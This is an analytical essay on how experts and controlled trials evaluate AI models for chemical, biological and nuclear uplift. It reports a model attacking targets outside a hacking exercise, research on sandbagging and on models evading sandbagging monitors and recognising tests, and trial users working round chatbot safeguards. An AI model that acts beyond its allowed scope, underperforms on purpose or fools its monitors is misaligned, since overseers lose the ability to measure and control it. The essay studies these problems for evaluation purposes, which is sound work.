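A model can give different answers to the same question, so testers can easily miss rare behaviour. OpenAI reports an example from outside CBRN. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the lower rate, a tester who ran the exercise 60 times would have about an 80% chance of seeing no such attack.

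The same arithmetic applies when an expert questions a model about weapons and gets no hazardous answers. Suppose the expert asks sixty independent questions. If the chance of a hazardous answer were 5% per question, the chance of getting none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. A much higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one hazardous answer. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 5% per question (more exactly, 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%).

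Five per cent is a high rate for something that people can repeat all day. Even if the true rate were 1%, the expert would get sixty harmless answers out of sixty more often than not. A user who asked three hundred such questions would then have a 95% chance of getting at least one hazardous answer.

The bound also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions within one conversation are not, because each answer depends on what came before. If the sixty questions came from ten conversations, and each conversation went well or badly as a whole, the expert has only ten observations and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Either bound applies only to the kind of questions the expert asked. Sixty questions on chemistry leave the rate for biology unknown, and a professor's questions are weak evidence about how the model would answer an amateur's.

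When an answer is alarming, people can read too much into one correct step. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An expert who checks one step will probably find it correct and may say so publicly, even though the full instructions contain at least one error about 65% of the time.

This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they may share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of the whole procedure. If the errors always occurred together, the chance of a fully correct set would be 90%. An error also doesn't always ruin the work, because a user might notice it and try again.

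Amazon's graders had to rate each step as if all the earlier steps had succeeded. This is the right way to get probabilities that can be multiplied together, and the graders also estimated the whole plan's chance of success separately. But a reader who sees only high ratings for the individual steps can greatly overestimate that chance.

### When the expert finds nothing

If an expert finds little cause for concern, the reason may be the model's limited ability, weak elicitation or safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of developers' reports may be unable to tell which.

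Small differences in wording can make a model look incapable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of real use. GPT-5.4 identified at most 5% of certain test exchanges as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin. A tester who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. The study didn't test weapons capability, but an expert who spent an afternoon questioning a model about weapons with only one wording could make the same mistake.

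Safeguards can mislead a tester even when the model never openly refuses, because an evasive answer looks much like one from a model that doesn't know. Safeguards may also depend on who is asking. OpenAI says it trained Astra so that its refusals can become more cautious for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A scientist who spends a week asking about pathogens from an ordinary account could conceivably trigger that caution, and would then be judging more guarded answers than a new user would get.

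More troublingly, the model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform on tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two with more powerful tools. Because the first team was trying to deceive the second, these results are more relevant to a dishonest developer than to a model that starts hiding its abilities unprompted.

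Astra can do something similar without special training. OpenAI reports that the model, when told to, could underperform in ways that even monitors designed to catch sandbagging missed. The company stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also acknowledges that deliberate underperformance is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability when only the model's actions are visible. An expert who reads a chatbot's answers faces much the same difficulty.

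A multiple-choice test can offer a clue that someone is hiding knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers will score at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. A free conversation has no chance level, so it can't offer this clue. The clue may not appear even on multiple-choice tests, because the small models in that study, when prompted to underperform, favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones.

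Developers can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, which outside experts often don't see. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic used a model to check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it. Thezvi suspects this will stop being true just when the danger is greatest. This worry seems fair because Astra is better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

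### Models that recognise a test

A model could hardly underperform only on tests unless it could recognise them. Li and colleagues had twelve models rate how test-like 746 transcripts were, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models had rated the one from a test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

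Most of the test transcripts were chats, many of them short questions and answers, so the figures may not carry over to a long conversation with a scientist. Such a conversation could be harder to recognise as a test because it is informal and unscripted. On the other hand, one of the questions the team wrote for the models was whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good response would look like, which describes a biosecurity expert testing a chatbot fairly well.

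Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage and saw little of either in Astra, but it said the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

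A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities that vary independently. Li and colleagues measured only recognition. There is good evidence that current models can often recognise a test and that at least one can hide ability when told to, but much weaker evidence that a model would hide weapons knowledge without being told to.

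Awareness of being tested might even cause false alarms. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A chatbot might answer a question about a pathogen more freely if it inferred that the question came from a safety tester rather than a stranger.

### How far a verdict should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule combines these errors into a single estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone questions a model there is a 10% chance that it gives material uplift, and that an expert is 90% likely to be alarmed if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't.

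Among 1,000 such models, 100 would give material uplift, and the expert would be alarmed by 90 of those and by 540 of the other 900. Of the 630 alarms, 90 would be justified, so an alarm raises the probability of material uplift from 10% to only about 14%. The expert would be calm about 370 models, of which 10 would give uplift, so a calm verdict lowers the probability to about 3%.

A hazardous answer can be correct and still give nobody much uplift, so a 60% rate of false alarms need not reflect badly on the expert. In the Amazon trial, the model gave expert-level answers in all four domains but material uplift in only one. Four results from one model are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they don't suggest that 60% is too high.

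A more sensitive expert would hardly help. Even if the expert never missed a model with material uplift, an alarm would raise the probability of such uplift to only 16%. If the false alarm rate fell from 60% to 10%, however, an alarm would raise that probability to 50%. That would require the expert to react specifically to signs of uplift, and it isn't clear that a conversation with a model contains many.

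The starting probability also matters, and it depends on the model and the user. Anthropic believes that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, so 10% would be too low for that model and those users. If the starting probability is 50%, an alarmed verdict raises it to 60% and a calm one lowers it to 20%.

At the original 10% base rate, a calm verdict is more informative than an alarmed one, but only if elicitation is good. Suppose that in half of all sessions poor prompting fails to bring out the model's knowledge, whether or not the model would give uplift. The expert is then alarmed by 45 of the 100 models with material uplift and 270 of the other 900. The probability of uplift after an alarmed verdict is still about 14%, because both alarm rates have fallen by half. But the expert is now calm about 685 models, 55 of which would give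 uplift, so a calm verdict lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%, instead of to 3%. Safeguards that hide a model's knowledge in half of all sessions would have the same effect on a verdict about its ability.

Deliberate underperformance could do more damage, because it might be more common among the capable models. If 80% of sessions failed with the 100 models that would give uplift, and 50% failed with the rest, a model that received a reassuring verdict would have an 11.5% probability of giving uplift, slightly above the starting probability. The 80% figure is invented, and nobody has shown that current models behave this way when experts ask about weapons. But Li and colleagues found that the newest models were the best at recognising when they were being tested, so it would be unwise to assume that such failures are spread evenly.

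## Nuclear weapons: secret knowledge and scarce material

The people best placed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons have security clearances, and the law may forbid them to tell even the model's developer whether an answer was correct. A virologist who finds an answer alarming, by contrast, can tell colleagues what was right about it, even if the details are never published. A correct answer about nuclear weapons is also less useful to the person who receives it, because they would still need fissile material to build one.

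### Material and plant

A state that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Dennis gives this list in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* and calls it incomplete. A chatbot could perhaps do part of the physicists' work, but it can't supply the uranium or plutonium, the fissile material that sustains the explosive chain reaction.

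Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that producing fissile material either gives off detectable traces or requires large, visible installations, while the final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. International monitoring therefore concentrates on the material, and a state that tries to make it in secret risks discovery long before it has a weapon.

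Scarce material also limits how much design advice can help. If a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material and then a 1 in 20 chance of producing a working weapon, its overall chance is 1 in 20,000. Flawless advice on everything after acquisition would raise that to 1 in 1,000. This twentyfold gain would be alarming, but only advice that helped the group get the material could raise the chance further.

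Those figures are invented, but nuclear security experts seem to agree that material is the larger obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, consulted them in 2025, and its *Research Update* (2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck.

### What three physicists worked out from public sources

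The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far someone could get in designing a nuclear weapon from public information. The name refers to the worry that an unknown number of further countries would acquire the bomb. In the spring of 1964, Livermore gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could read the open literature and get unclassified help with computing and technical work, but they had to avoid classified information.

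Livermore had allowed one year for the project. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and their design underwent a hypothetical test in April 1967. According to the National Security Archive (2025), it took about three person-years. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told the pair afterwards that their weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a lorry could have carried it.

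The experiment had one team and no comparison group, so it shows only that some able physicists could do this. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it, since Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime designers, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published after 1945. The team's report discusses possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

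The experiment may have made the task look too hard, because the team chose the more difficult of the two designs used in 1945. They chose it partly because it was the more interesting problem, and admitted that the other would have taken much less time. In a critique of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

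Any claim that AI helps with weapon design has to be compared with this baseline. If a model gave a correct design to a physicist as good as Dobson, the uplift would mostly be the time he saved, because he could have produced the design himself with a library and a 1960s computer. A novice might gain far more. But a correct design would not show that the model had learned any secrets, since the Livermore team apparently needed none.

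### Why a paper design is not a weapon

The Livermore report also estimated the cost of the rest of the programme, beyond the design work that had occupied two or three physicists. It assumed laboratories, factories and workshops that could produce five to ten weapons a year. Plutonium was the largest expense. In the money of the time, the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, and then about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

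Even a country with plutonium and a weapon design still has to build the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this takes tacit knowledge. They suggest that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do more than copy earlier work.

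In an article for The Independent, the two recalled that the Manhattan Project's physicists had expected trouble producing the material but very little turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

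The Nth Country Experiment shows that able people can get the explicit part of the knowledge from public sources, but it hardly affects MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about the rest. The final report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, and the physicists who wrote it thought the design credible without an explosive test. But no machine shop tried, and the Manhattan Project's physicists had been confident about the engineering too. Frank himself held a view similar to MacKenzie and Spinardi's. He said that a stolen set of official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring the understanding would be much more difficult.

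Whether AI could change this depends partly on why the knowledge is unwritten. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the pair's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A model might use technical manuals and scientific papers to reconstruct knowledge that nobody has written down, but a chatbot can't convey knowledge that can't be put into words.

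Allison and Herzog expect models to lower the barrier by guiding less experienced staff through the work. They cite a contrary argument from Montgomery that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as complexity, weak institutions and the need for tacit knowledge slowed earlier programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is now so common that most states already have people skilled in using it. This seems to answer only part of Montgomery's point, because someone can be skilled with a chatbot without knowing how to machine a difficult metal.

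Allison and Herzog's formal model doesn't settle the dispute. It subtracts an index of the world's ability to detect a secret programme from an index of a state's ability to hide one. They chose the starting values (50 for detection and 20 for concealment) and the growth curves themselves, and they offer the result as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

### Judges who may not speak

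The people supervising the Livermore experiment knew the secrets, so any reaction from them could have helped the designers. Anyone who tests an AI model on nuclear weapons now faces the same difficulty. Livermore's managers kept the team apart from the rest of the laboratory and required all communication with the supervising committee to be in writing, to prevent leaks through what Frank called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore.

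US law adds a second difficulty, because information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. The physicists therefore needed security clearances for their own ideas. Frank told his audiences that just two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. More than half a century later, the Department of Energy still withheld the bibliography and the major conclusions.

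In 1976, the government applied the same law to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who had designed a weapon on paper from public information, hoping to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. It classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* uses his case to suggest that the law might one day apply to AI models as well. If a model produced a correct and sensitive design, the tester who received it could be in the same position as Phillips.

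Secrecy limits what an expert can report. If a cleared physicist puts ten questions to a model, telling the developer that the fourth answer was right would confirm a secret, and saying it was wrong would rule out one possibility. Even a score of six out of ten reveals a little to anyone who has the questions and answers. The physicist can avoid the problem by giving only a general verdict, but then outsiders can't tell whether the verdict was careful.

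### What the NNSA and Anthropic have disclosed

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, has been testing Anthropic's models since April 2024. Axios made this public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA experts started with Claude 3 Sonnet. The pilot programme also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

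Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Such a setting presumably removes one obstacle to a serious test by letting officials ask questions they could never type into a commercial chatbot, but it doesn't make the results any easier to publish.

Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive, though the company planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. In August 2025 Anthropic described a year of red teaming by NNSA staff, but again gave no capability result. Its account does not give the number of questions, the share that the model answered correctly, or a comparison with what the same people could have found without the model.

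Anthropic's later reporting also gives little space to nuclear risk. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the section on radiological and nuclear risks takes up part of one page, while the biological evaluations run to about twelve pages. A shorter section gives readers less to check, though it may not reflect how much testing was done, especially when the tester can't publish.

Anthropic and the NNSA's later work does not reveal the result of the testing. They built a tool that detects conversations about nuclear weapons. They may have done so because the testing found something, but the tool could equally be a precaution for later models. When Anthropic introduced it, the company said that models were becoming more capable and needed watching, which would be true whatever the NNSA had found in 2024.

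### What the classifier's 96% measures

The tool is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list in a form they could share with people not cleared to see the underlying secrets. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial conversations, starting from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA then checked their labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier over repeated rounds.

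In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

These figures do not measure uplift. The classifier labels conversations by whether they are about building a weapon, and it can do this correctly whether or not the model's answers are useful. If two models were asked the same alarming question and one gave nonsense while the other gave an expert answer, a good classifier would flag both conversations.

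The 96% accuracy is not a reliable guide to how the classifier performs in real use, where harmful conversations are very rare. If the classifier made no mistakes on harmless conversations and missed 5.2% of harmful ones, an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052). A classifier that labelled every conversation harmless would be right nearly all the time in real use, but would have scored only 27% on this test set.

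The number of harmless test conversations also limits what the perfect score on them can show. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in total, so roughly 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 independent conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Even a 1% rate would matter, because among 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, 20 of them harmful, a classifier with that rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 19 justified ones.

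Anthropic saw false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of real traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Both are signs that the safeguard works in practice. But the red teamers were using deliberately worrying prompts, and someone with a real weapons project would have more reason to be discreet.

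### Whether a model can know what nobody showed it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she reasons, officials learn very little when they probe it and get none, and a classifier to stop it from revealing them is pointless. Her objection was part of a wider argument about whether the classifier would work, which Gault (2025) covered for WIRED in *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

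Khlaaf has a point that a reassuring result from the NNSA would be as ambiguous as any other expert's failure to find something. But a single correct answer that the government holds secret would have shown that the model can produce such information, and the NNSA is one of the few organisations that could recognise it. Her objection therefore depends partly on a result that neither side has published.

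It also assumes that a model can produce only information it was given. The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that people aren't limited in this way, because Dobson and Selden worked out a design from published physics and a good deal of calculation, without seeing a classified one. A model trained on much of the same literature might do the same, if it can reason well enough.

Allison and Herzog think the newest models of 2025 were becoming competent at specialised scientific and engineering work, though often only in narrow areas and less reliably than a human researcher. They add that developers have commercial reasons to improve these skills, whether or not anyone wants help with weapons. Competence in general science is still far from enough to produce a workable weapon. The three physicists were unusually able, took three years, and could check one another's work.

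A model might also assemble a secret from pieces that are each public. This takes less brilliance than inference, and language models are well suited to it because they can search and combine far more text than a person can read. Some of the pieces may themselves be secrets that were published by accident, as the Livermore team suspected of a few things it read. A developer that keeps classified documents out of the training data cannot easily remove such leaks, because the people who could identify them may not be allowed to point them out.

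The best evidence for Khlaaf's view comes from the weapons laboratories. Siva Rajamanickam, of Sandia National Laboratories, said that commercial models "often fall short" when staff ask them questions relevant to the NNSA's mission, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. He said this was because the models had never seen the specialised data, an explanation close to Khlaaf's.

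However, Rajamanickam's remark was general, with no scores or examples, and he made it while explaining why his laboratory was building its own model. A model could also fail the laboratories' questions and still do well on a beginner's. Staff who maintain a modern arsenal may need to know things that exist only in their own records, while someone attempting a crude first weapon would ask about much older and more widely published physics.

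Sandia's project may also, in time, weaken the objection's premise that the models have never been trained on the secrets. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype that trains at all three sites, and they exchange the model's parameters but not the data. The NNSA says it will need to keep training models on classified data, and the laboratories are still studying how to ensure that a model doesn't memorise or reproduce its training data. A model trained on classified data wouldn't be a public chatbot, but its parameters would be well worth stealing.

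I think Khlaaf goes too far in calling the classifier pointless, though that depends on what one wants from it. It would be pointless for protecting secrets that Claude doesn't have, but it can still flag someone trying to get help with a weapon, which is worth knowing even if Claude's help would have been useless. Her argument is much stronger against anyone who cites the NNSA's involvement as proof that Claude is safe or dangerous.

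### Testing without secrets

In 2024 OpenAI tested the nuclear capability of o1, one of its first reasoning models, using only unclassified information. Experts questioned the model in free conversation, and OpenAI also gave it 222 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 system card that it could not assess certain steps in developing a weapon because it had no access to classified information.

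That limit affects the answer key as well as the questions. When the people who write the key have only public sources, a high score means that the model knows what is in those sources. The test would have no questions about anything the model had worked out beyond them. If the public literature were wrong on some point, perhaps because the people who know the right answer are not allowed to correct it, a model that gave the right answer would lose a mark.

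The result for o1 is now only of historical interest, since OpenAI has replaced the model several times. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. None of these ratings is specific to nuclear weapons, but this doesn't mean that Astra is harmless in the nuclear domain or that OpenAI did no nuclear testing.

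The Frontier Model Forum has tried another way to avoid the secrecy problem: asking about something other than weapon design. During 2025, it worked with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) to bring together experts on AI and on nuclear security. They said early on that progress on weapons would be hard without highly classified information, so they turned to the security of civilian nuclear sites. They focused on the two outcomes they considered most severe: the theft of material that could be used in a weapon, and sabotage that releases radiation.

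The experts consider getting the material the hardest step, which seems right, because someone who wants a weapon gains more from help with that than from a better design. They thought AI might in theory help an attacker find weaknesses by combining scattered public information, plan an attack in more detail, or deceive staff at a site. They called these ideas preliminary and expected AI to accelerate existing threats more than create new ones.

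Shifting the focus from weapons to sites doesn't remove the secrecy problem. The Forum first suggests that this shift effectively avoids the problem, but then lists restricted information about site security as the first challenge for AI developers. A tester can't tell whether a plan for a break-in would succeed without knowing how the guards, barriers and alarms at that site work, and the operators have good reasons not to share this. A government investigator can at least visit a site, as the GAO's team did when it checked the chatbots' plan for attacking the electrical grid.

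The experts also doubted that testers could find much knowledge in this domain that is harmful in itself, as a protocol for a dangerous virus might be. Facts about a site become dangerous mainly when combined with its weaknesses. Expert questioning is poorly suited to this problem because testers judge answers one at a time. The Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on stress-testing the sites than on the models' capabilities.

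A report that the VCDNP published from the same meetings concludes that reducing these risks will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. That may well be right, since guards and fences protect against attackers whichever model they use, if any. But AI companies founded the Forum, which supported the report and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The report does recommend that developers keep talking to nuclear security experts.

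Other meetings have mostly been about different dangers. More than 60 people attended a discussion in Washington in February 2026. The resulting paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), is mainly about using AI in the command and control of existing weapons. But participants also said that policymakers often don't understand the models in enough detail and that developers often don't understand how nuclear operations work, which is a problem here as well.

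The Forum says its future work may cover tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Even good tests of this kind would have to omit any comparison between what the model worked out and what the government knows to be true, because only cleared judges can make it.

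## Controlled trials that compare written plans with and without the model

An expert who questions a model has to guess what a novice could have done without it. In an uplift trial, some participants do the task without the model, so the organisers can measure the difference. In many of these trials, participants only write attack plans or answer questions. The results bear on the third of the five claims, that people with the model do better than people without it, but only for work done at a desk.

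### How an uplift trial works

Suppose a hundred motorcycle owners agree to test a repair chatbot. If they choose for themselves whether to use it, the chatbot group may include more people who enjoy fiddling with machines and would have done better anyway. The organisers therefore assign each owner to a group at random, by tossing a coin. The groups may still differ at the start, but only by chance, and statisticians can work out how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

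The owners without the chatbot get baseline resources, such as the manual and a search engine. The others should get the same resources plus the chatbot, because the organisers want to know what the chatbot adds to a search engine. If they got the chatbot alone, the trial would measure whether it beats a search engine. Everyone then writes a repair plan for the same fault with the same time limit.

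Mechanics score the plans by blinded review, without knowing who had the chatbot. Otherwise, a mechanic who expects chatbots to be brilliant might score plans written with one too highly. Blinding is difficult because chatbots have a recognisable style, so the mechanic may be able to guess who used one.

Finally, the organisers compare the average scores. A gap of one point means little if individual scores vary widely, so statisticians often express the gap in standard deviations, which measure that variation. They also calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the chatbot made no difference. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. This test doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter, and it can fail to detect a real one.

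### The first biological trials

RAND gave 15 teams of researchers seven weeks to plan a biological attack, as Mouton, Lucas and Guest report in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Each team had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use only the internet and others to use the internet and one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans' feasibility on a 9-point scale.

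The main comparison covered 12 of the teams, eight with a chatbot and four without. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of that time could help with.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from 12 teams. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would be a tenth of the scale, which Amazon's team later treated as material. The result is therefore compatible with the chatbot hindering the teams, having no effect, or giving material uplift.

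Other results also suggested that the chatbots weren't much use. No plan scored in the range the judges called satisfactory. One of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet, though its refusals are weak evidence of what the model knew. A team's members seemed to matter more than its tools. The highest score went to an extra team of people skilled with language models, who did well mainly by reading scientific papers. Fewer judges scored their plan, though, and it didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

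The result is now mostly of historical interest. A year later, RAND published an analysis by Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title states nearly the opposite conclusion about newer models.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and blinded graders scored the answers out of 10.

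Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on average by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the team had assessed only total accuracy, which would have made the correction unnecessary.

The biologists gained more than the students, but the trial can't show whether this was because of their expertise or because their model didn't refuse dangerous questions. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get past its safeguards.

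### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task, either with models or without. Participants with AI access could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and check one against another.

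Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. According to the abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. The share rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

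On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. These scores do not establish that novices with models match experts, because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

The models usually did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. A high score on a question set can therefore overstate what ordinary users get from a model. But Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the gap might shrink as people learn when to trust them.

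People with models were also more confident, with some justification. When they said they were completely sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. An attacker who was wrong more than half the time when completely sure would run into trouble, but might hurt people first.

In one of the eight task sets, access to models gave no advantage. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The organisers had given everyone the main scientific paper for this task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for literature. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from models helping participants find the right source. This explanation is uncertain because the instructions also accidentally left out a required part of the question.

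The team searched the participants' written comments for signs of difficulty and found none in 89.6% of cases. The abstract says that these participants reported little difficulty in getting relevant information despite safeguards, but a person who doesn't mention an obstacle may have overcome it easily or may never have met it.

Six of the eight task sets depend on the same ten people, so the trial is better evidence about the questions than about novices in general. The participants also answered separate questions with known answers, and did not have to decide which questions to ask or combine the answers into a plan.

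### Amazon's trial in all four CBRN domains

In Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues asked for whole plans and defined novices separately for each domain. For chemical, biological and radiological plans, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but no completed degree in it. For nuclear plans, they needed no science education and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

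The trial had three groups in each domain:

- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

This design gave two measures of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people use the model to write a plan from scratch. To measure it, the team compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans the other two groups wrote on the first day. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use the model to revise a plan they already have. To measure that, the team compared the crossover group's second versions with its first versions.

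All participants in a domain worked on the same scenario, which fixed the attacker's character, budget and target. In three domains, the attacker was one person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear domain, he was a smuggler with $75,000. Participants had six hours on the first day, and the crossover group had another four on the second. Participants knew the model only by an invented name, and staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before grading.

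Most of the technical graders had a doctorate in a relevant science or were close to one, had specific weapons expertise, or had done technical work at nuclear reactors for decades. They scored each step of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The operational graders estimated the attacker's chance of getting through each step and the security forces' chance of stopping him.

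Uplift counted as material only if, on at least one measure, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the measure's range. That is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. Both the generative and the revisionist comparison had to meet this standard.

### Expert-level answers without material uplift

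The table shows the graders' ratings of the model's instruction alongside the verdicts on uplift. The second and third columns give the number of plans in the generative comparison.

| Domain | Plans written with the model | Plans written without it | Expert-level ratings | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 92 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 49 | 90 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 35 | 85 | 68% | Yes |
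| Nuclear | 46 | 89 | 26% | No |

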